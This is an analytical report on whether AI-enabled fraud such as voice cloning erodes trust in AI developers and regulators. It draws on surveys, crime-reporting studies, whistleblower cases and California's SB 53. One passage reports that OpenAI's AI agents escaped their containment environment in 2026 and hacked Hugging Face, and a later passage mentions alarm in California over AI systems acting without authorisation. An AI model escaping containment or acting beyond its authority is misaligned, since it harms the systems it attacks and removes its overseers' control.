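When a criminal clones a voice, a victim could blame the company that made the cloning tool, the phone company that connected the call, the bank that sent the money or the government that allowed it.

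The evidence on whom the public blames is indirect. Most Americans told Gallup that the government was doing too little to prevent scams, but the question did not mention AI. In the British regulator's survey of payment fraud victims, social media companies lost the trust of more victims than any other institution, so victims can evidently blame a company that carried the fraud without committing it. The survey's list of institutions did not include an AI developer, so it does not show how many victims would have lost trust in one.

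Experts put most of the responsibility for AI risks on developers and governments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings over three rounds between September and November 2025, and could revise them after seeing the group's answers and reasons. For each of 24 risks, they rated the responsibility of seven groups from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose models typically received 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 or 3.

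These ratings cover almost all the risks in general, and several features of the study make them hard to apply to fraud:

- Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and 93 of the 272 claimed expertise in fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.
- That category also included plagiarism and the creation of humiliating or sexual images.
- The study defined responsibility as a mixture of having a duty to act, being able to act and contributing to the harm. A regulator could receive a high rating because it ought to act, without having done anything wrong.
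- Companies that make voice-cloning tools would mostly count as developers of specialised AI, a separate group from the makers of general-purpose models.

The participant who compared AI regulators to judges added that the maker of a lock pick has a very different kind of responsibility for crime. A voice-cloning company resembles the lock-pick maker, so a victim may reasonably be angry with the company and with a regulator for different reasons. Other participants were less forgiving of regulators, and one wrote that governance bodies had even more responsibility than private companies because protecting the public is ultimately their job.

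The ratings show what a group of experts think ought to happen. Many of the experts had put themselves forward, and most worked in Europe or North America. A fraud victim without their knowledge may blame the most familiar AI company. In the United States that is probably OpenAI, since 44% of adults used ChatGPT in 2026, compared with 24% for Google's Gemini and 6% for Anthropic's Claude. This is an inference from usage, as the surveys did not ask whom people would blame.

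### What developers have done about fraud

Developers have given the public reasons for both blame and credit. In an October 2025 report on misuse, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to commit them. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude models were among those used by a messaging bot for romance scammers, which had more than 10,000 users a month.

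These accounts could raise trust, because a company that hid such cases would look worse if they came out. They could also lower it, because readers may learn, perhaps for the first time, that scammers use the product. The companies choose what to publish, and outsiders cannot easily check how much misuse the companies miss.

Voice-cloning companies have a weaker record. Four of the six products Consumer Reports assessed relied on a tick-box to prevent cloning without permission, while the other two, from Descript and Resemble AI, made it harder. A customer who knew this could trust some companies and not others, which is the well-placed trust O'Neill recommends. The person whose voice a scammer copies has no such choice, because the scammer picks the product.

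Social media companies may attract more anger than AI regulators or developers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had internally projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta said the estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements.

Meta is also an AI developer, and 14% of US adults use its chatbot. A person who loses money through a fake advertisement on Facebook may trust Meta less with AI, even if the criminals made the advertisement without AI. A poll about AI companies would record the loss of trust but not the reason.

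Large companies seldom mention AI-enabled fraud in their public documents. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined annual reports and other publications from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 29% acknowledged AI-enabled fraud and scams as a risk, and the researchers estimate that only 11% of the top 1,000 do so. Among the top 100, the share was 49% in industries that the Delphi experts considered extremely vulnerable to fraud and 14% in those they considered moderately vulnerable.

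Across all 24 risks, companies that experts considered more responsible for a risk because of their role were no more likely than other companies to acknowledge it. Most of the top 100 reported some measure to reduce AI risks but rarely explained which risk it was meant to address, so readers often could not tell what a company was doing about scams.

Silence in an annual report is weak evidence of neglect, since a company may fight fraud without writing about it. An acknowledgement is also weak evidence of responsibility, because a bank that warns investors about criminals using AI counts the same as a developer that admits its own model could help them. The sample covered only listed companies, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic, and small voice-cloning companies would not have been large enough to qualify. Few fraud victims read annual reports, and their opinion of a developer is more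 likely to come from the news or from using its products.

### Attempts to measure the link directly

*Deepfakes and the Erosion of U.S. Democracy* (Ringdahl, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of California, Irvine, reports an experiment that came close to testing whether fakes affect trust in the people who regulate AI. Ringdahl recruited 104 people, mostly students, through personal and university networks and showed them two 30-second clips of former President Barack Obama. One group saw two authentic clips, and the other saw an authentic clip followed by a deepfake.

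Support for stronger rules on technologies such as deepfakes was high across both groups, averaging 4.41 out of 5. Trust in the government to pass effective AI laws, the experiment's closest measure of trust in AI's overseers, averaged 2.88, which is not reliably different from the midpoint of 3. Ringdahl reported only the average for all participants, so the result does not show whether the deepfake affected this trust.

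The main finding about trust was that, among people who saw the deepfake, those who found it more realistic were more likely to say they had lost trust in political figures. The correlation was 0.25, so how realistic the clip seemed accounted for only about 6% of the variation in answers. People who already distrusted politicians may also have been more inclined to believe that Obama had said what the deepfake showed.

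The experiment has other weaknesses. Participants unknowingly chose their own group by picking "Hotdog" or "Hamburger", instead of being assigned at random. The fake Obama swore in a way the real one seldom does in public, and 85% of those who saw the clip identified it as the fake. Most importantly, the clip was not a scam, so nobody lost money or had reason to think that a regulator had failed them. The study is too small and too different from fraud to support a conclusion in either direction about trust in AI's overseers.

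The larger surveys each cover only part of the question. Gallup asked about scams in one survey and about trust in businesses' use of AI in another. The Pennsylvania researchers broke down their results by party, age and use of AI, but not by whether people had been defrauded.

The evidence lacks a survey that measures both experience of scams and trust in AI regulators and developers among the same people, ideally before and after some of them are defrauded. Such a survey would have to name particular bodies, because confidence in "the government" depends heavily on who is president. It would also have to ask victims whom they blame and whether they think AI was involved.

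Interviews from before the fraud would be especially important for AI scams, because people who already distrust AI companies may be quicker to decide that a strange voice on the phone was a clone.

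## What lower trust would do to the legitimacy of oversight

If AI-enabled fraud lowered trust in the bodies that oversee AI, those bodies could carry on much as before unless people also reported fewer problems, supported fewer rules or refused to accept official decisions. Studies of crime victims suggest that trust in the police is more closely related to what people say they would report than to what they actually report. Distrust can even increase support for regulation, depending on whom people distrust. Disobedience is a smaller worry because AI laws mostly apply to a few large companies.

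### Whether people who distrust the police still report fraud

Tom Tyler's theory predicts that people who see the authorities as less fair and legitimate will cooperate with them less, and so report less crime. Reporting is important because the police seldom learn of a fraud unless somebody tells them.

Graham, Kulig and Cullen (2020), in *Willingness to report crime to the police*, found support for the theory in people's intentions to report crime. They asked 534 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, how likely they would be to report each of ten imagined crimes. Views on procedural justice strongly predicted both willingness to report and belief that the police would catch the offender. Respondents were slightly less willing to report online crimes than physical ones, and thought an arrest less likely.

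In *Reporting fraud victimization to the police*, Koning, Junger and Veldkamp (2025) studied 608 cases of fraud among members of a Dutch population panel and found that only 11.8% of the victims had gone to the police. They tested many possible influences on reporting, including trust in the police, self-blame, personality, self-control and loneliness, but only two were consistently related to it. Victims reported more often when the fraud was more serious and less often when they lived in urban areas.

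The gap between what people say they would do and what they do probably explains much of the disagreement. Van de Weijer, Leukfeldt and Van der Zee (2020), in *Reporting cybercrime victimization*, asked 595 Dutch people about both. Two-thirds said they would report the imaginary crimes, but only one in seven of those who had been victims of online crime had gone to the police, according to a summary from the researchers' institute, NSCR's *Victim of online crime sees little use in reporting to the police* (2020). People's opinion of the police may shape their answer to a hypothetical question but matter much less than the trouble of filing a report when they decide whether to report a real crime.

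The Dutch result on trust is not conclusive. Only about 72 of the 608 victims had reported the fraud, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Doubt about the police may also be too common to distinguish the people who report from those who don't. One of the most frequent reasons victims gave for not reporting was that the police would do nothing. If nearly all victims believe this, including the few who report, the data will show little connection between the belief and reporting, even though it discourages many people.

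Timukaite and Buil-Gil (2025), in *Trust in the police and crime reporting*, also found that victims of violent crime in England and Wales were no more likely to report it if they trusted the police to be effective, though a weapon or an injury did make a difference. But the researchers tested trust in effectiveness, whereas Tyler's theory gives more weight to fairness.

Many victims of online crime tell someone other than the police. In the Netherlands, 48% of victims told the police or another agency or person in 2024, but only 18% notified the police (CBS, the national statistics office, *More victims of online crime in 2024*). In a February 2026 poll of Americans, 55% were very or extremely confident that they would know how to report a scam to their bank or card company, but only about a quarter were as confident about reporting one to federal or state law enforcement (Claims Journal,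 *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?*, 2026). Clearer instructions on how to report could therefore raise the number of reports without any change in trust.

### Who would report an AI incident

Victims make most fraud reports, but AI laws rely mainly on companies to report incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that some regulations require AI developers, providers and deployers to report incidents, and that some writers also want to support voluntary reports from private individuals, researchers and journalists. A member of the public deciding whether to tell an AI office about a cloned voice is in much the same position as the Dutch fraud victims, so how serious the fraud was and whether they knew where to report it would probably matter more than trust.

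A company must report an incident that meets the legal definition, even if its managers distrust the regulator. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). More public trust in the state would not have made the incident reportable.

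Companies have discretion over how much they disclose. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study focused on India, lists reasons they hold back, including damage to their reputation, fear of reprisals from regulators and a lack of trust among the parties involved. The trust that matters here is the company's trust in the regulator and in the firms it deals with, and news about scams gives a developer's lawyers little reason to trust either one more or less.

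According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), such reporting systems work well when regulators and industry have a common interest in the risk, agencies have staff to read the reports, and the forms are easy to use. The report also recommends passing information to agencies with authority over the harm. For a voice-cloning scam, that could mean the FTC or the police, whom victims already know better than an AI office.

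Trust may matter most among employees who reveal what their company has hidden. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 cases from 1978 to 2020 in 15 industries, randomly chosen from public lists of notable whistleblowers. More than 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. In 12 cases, the whistleblower had doubted that a tip would lead to action. In 5 they had not, and in the other 13 the evidence was unclear.

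All these people spoke up despite any doubts, so the cases cannot show how many others stayed silent. They do suggest that doubt about the result of reporting is a common obstacle, even for people determined enough to become famous for it. Half of the 30 people first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Similarly, an AI company's employee might turn to a regulator only after managers had ignored the problem, and would then need to believe that the regulator would act.

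One of the few outsiders in the sample was Harry Markopolos, who repeatedly gave the SEC evidence against Bernard Madoff. The commission later set up a whistleblower programme, which received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year. Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 people handle them. A potential whistleblower at an AI company would learn more about a regulator from how it treated earlier tips than from its failure to stop phone scams. AI-enabled fraud would affect whistleblowing mainly if the regulator spent so much time on scam complaints that it neglected tips from insiders.

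### Why distrust can increase support for rules

Aghion and colleagues used a mathematical model to explain why people might want corrupt officials to regulate business. In the model, families raise their children to be either honest or dishonest, and the children may grow up to run businesses. Each dishonest owner harms everyone, for example by polluting or cheating, while honest owners do no harm. Voters decide whether owners need an official's permission to trade. The officials come from the same population, so they are as likely as anyone else to be dishonest. Honest officials refuse permission, and dishonest ones sell it for a bribe.

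α is the share of people who are honest, and e is the cost that dishonest owners would impose on each person if everyone were dishonest. A business earns its owner 1/2 on average, so without regulation the average person ends up with 1/2 − (1 − α)e. With regulation, only dishonest owners who bribe dishonest officials can trade, and the average person ends up with ((1 − α)²/2) × (3/4 − e). The table compares these results when e is 2, a value chosen for illustration.

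| Share of people who are honest | Average result without regulation | Average result with regulation | What voters choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.30 | −0.01 | No regulation |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 | Regulation |
| 20% | −1.10 | −0.40 | Regulation |

In this example, voters prefer regulation whenever fewer than about 73% of people are honest. When only 20% are honest, four officials in five take bribes, but regulation still does less damage than letting every dishonest owner trade freely. Voters therefore have a reason to want regulation even if they don't respect the regulator.

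The evidence is consistent with parts of this account. Countries where people distrust each other more tend to require more steps to open a business legally. Differences in distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps across as many as 57 countries. The correlation did not hold among poor countries taken separately.

Individuals' support for a larger government role varies with whom they distrust. The economists used a World Values Survey question that asks people to choose a point from 1 to 10 between individuals providing for themselves and the government taking more responsibility. People who distrusted companies answered 0.20 points closer to the government's side than others did, and people who distrusted other people answered 0.16 points closer. Distrust of civil servants made no detectable difference. The gaps are small, and the question is about providing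 for people, not regulating businesses.

A 2006 survey in 28 formerly communist countries came closer to testing the claim about distrusted governments. Respondents said whether a planned economy might sometimes be preferable to a market economy. People who distrusted foreign companies were 7.8 percentage points more likely to prefer planning than those who did not. The difference was 5.7 points for distrust of banks and 3.2 points for distrust of the government.

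This result is surprising if people withhold power from governments they distrust. But some of those respondents may have disliked their government because it had moved away from planning, in which case their preference for planning came before their distrust. Aghion and colleagues consider their findings consistent with distrust causing demand for regulation, but they don't claim to have proved it.

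### Why trust in government can also increase support

American data on AI show the opposite for government. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. The survey measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced forms, such as AI smarter than humans. The table shows the difference in support, in standard deviations, when one kind of trust was one standard deviation higher and the other kinds stayed the same.

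| Higher trust in | Support for slowing AI development | Support for banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Government | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 |
| AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.39 |

In both the American study and that of Aghion and colleagues, people who distrusted business wanted more state control. The results for government seem to conflict, but the two studies measured different beliefs. Two of the three questions in the American measure of government trust asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Someone who thinks officials are corrupt may still want them to block a dangerous business, but someone who thinks officials are powerless has little reason to ask for new rules.

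Bullock and colleagues also ran the analysis with only the direct question about trust in governments. The link between trust and support then fell to 0.09 for both slowing and banning AI. Belief that the government can regulate AI may therefore explain much of the original link.

People who said they trusted governments were less likely to support slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), but they also tended to trust AI companies. Among people with similar trust in companies and technology, the model links trust in governments to more support for slowing AI. A drop in trust in government alone could therefore have a different effect from a general loss of trust.

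A rough calculation illustrates this, treating the links in the table as causal effects, which the survey cannot establish. Suppose fraud lowered trust in both government and AI companies by one standard deviation. Support for slowing AI would rise by 0.04 standard deviations and support for bans would fall by 0.09, both small changes. If trust in AI technologies fell by the same amount, support would rise by 0.41 for slowing AI and 0.30 for bans. If fraud only made people think the government was helpless, support for both would fall.

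Perceived risk had a stronger link with support than any kind of trust. A more recent study, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found the same pattern in more countries. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was strong in all seven countries. People who thought AI was risky supported regulation more, but neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies made a detectable difference.

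The newer study asked whether AI requires regulation in general, and the American one asked about slowing or banning it. People may accept the general idea of regulation whatever they think of their government, but want to know who will be in charge before they agree to a ban. Neither study asked about fraud. If AI-enabled scams increase support for regulation, it is probably mostly because they make AI seem dangerous.

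Low confidence in the government has not stopped Americans from wanting AI rules. In early 2026, about two-thirds told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and about two-thirds told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. If both polls are accurate, at least three in ten adults held both views.

### Whether companies would stop complying

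Tyler also found that people who see the authorities as legitimate are more likely to obey the law. Walters and Bolger add that fair treatment may also lead to compliance directly. Legitimacy matters for ordinary policing because the police cannot watch everyone and depend on most people obeying the law without supervision.

The laws on the most advanced AI models bind only a few companies, and a regulator can watch each of them much more closely. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that European authorities have extensive investigative powers and do not just wait for reports. They must respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system, for example by recalling it, but the European Commission can choose whether to intervene when the most capable general-purpose models are involved.

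Managers can also feel obliged to obey a regulator that treats them fairly, so Tyler's theory may apply to them. But this sense of obligation would come from their own dealings with the regulator, so a drop in public trust would not directly change it. A developer that resented the EU AI Office might resist it even if the public admired it. Another might comply with an unpopular office because defying it would cost too much.

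Developers also help decide which rules they must obey. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that California's SB 53 lost some of its safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. Less than a year later, OpenAI called for amendments to expand the law's safeguards, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A company can ask for stricter rules because it thinks they are right, because they would also bind its competitors, or because it expects worse rules otherwise. Its request is therefore weak evidence that it accepts the regulator's authority.

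### The route through elected politicians

Public distrust of an AI regulator could affect companies more through politics than by making them less willing to obey it. Legislators write the laws, set agencies' budgets and can move duties from one office to another. If voters distrust the regulator, legislators might give it more power to fix the problem or close it. The outcome depends partly on whether voters think the regulator was too weak or should never have existed.

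In California, pressure recently led to stronger rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher AI safety bill in 2024 and later signed SB 53, which is narrower. In September 2026, facing alarm over AI systems acting without authorisation, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the state published its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

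The alarm in California was about AI systems acting on their own, and the governor could respond without any measured drop in trust in the state. Still, the case suggests that when a law fails to cover a frightening event, politicians may extend it rather than abandon it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad, so a failure there could also do damage outside the state.

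A smaller budget could harm oversight even if the law stayed the same. An office with too few staff would read tips late, miss incidents and give people a better reason to distrust it. Whistleblowers would then be less likely to come forward, and the office would have less to show legislators when it next asked for money. A loss of trust could plausibly lead to further loss through this cycle, but no study has followed it in an AI regulator.

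Courts would probably be less sensitive to public opinion. A judge who hears a company's challenge to an AI rule asks whether the regulator had the legal authority to make it and followed the required procedure, so an unpopular regulator can still win. Public opinion would matter more if it led legislators to change the law that the judge applies.

Developers' misuse teams have no legal mandate, so if the public stops trusting them, politicians can replace self-regulation with outside supervision. Many people would welcome this. Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to technology companies as the regulators of AI. Brazilians slightly preferred the companies, and respondents in India and South Africa had no clear preference. In the four countries that preferred governments, losing trust in developers'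 safeguards could weaken the safeguards' legitimacy and strengthen the case for public oversight.

### When distrust is accurate

It can be wrong to try to restore trust, because some overseers deserve to lose it. According to a Police Foundation paper, victims in England and Wales report fewer than a third of frauds to the police, and the police consider only 3.5% of reported cases suitable for investigation. Most victims who report get no service. Someone who expects the police to do nothing about a fraud is therefore usually right. A campaign that made victims more hopeful would make their expectations less accurate, and so would fail Onora O'Neill's standard that trust should be well placed.

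Such a campaign might work to some extent. In *When trust turns digital*, Jackson, Bradford and colleagues (2025) asked 638 people in the UK to report an imaginary crime online. Participants who first received a prompt meant to bring trust in the police to mind rated the reporting process as fairer and more efficient, and were more supportive of online reporting. A follow-up email written according to the principles of procedural justice also increased support. The police had not investigated anything for either group, so better police work did not cause the better ratings.

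General reassurance about AI has been less effective. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a study in which giving citizens information about ethical AI in government projects had little effect on their trust or their support for the projects. Their existing privacy concerns and trust in government or AI were better predictors. A regulator that relied on reassurance could therefore fail to persuade people even if it had a good case.

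A stronger and honest argument for encouraging reports is that they can be useful even if nobody investigates the particular case. NSCR points out that reports help the police spot trends, find offenders and decide where to put money and staff. It recommends telling victims what will happen to their report and how likely the police are to find the offender. Some victims may then decide not to report, but those who do will have less reason to feel cheated afterwards.

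Beri and Baker suggest that an AI whistleblower office could build trust by getting endorsements from officials and industry leaders, and by having enough staff and money to process tips well. Only the staff and money would make the office more deserving of trust. An endorsement from the head of an AI company might even worry employees who wanted to report that company.

Distrust can also be unfair to an overseer, as when a fraud victim blames California's AI office for a cloned voice. The office has no power over ordinary scams and would do nothing wrong by explaining this, but the explanation would not justify the gap in the law. If people think someone should check who is allowed to clone a voice, their complaint belongs with the legislators, who have not given anyone that job.
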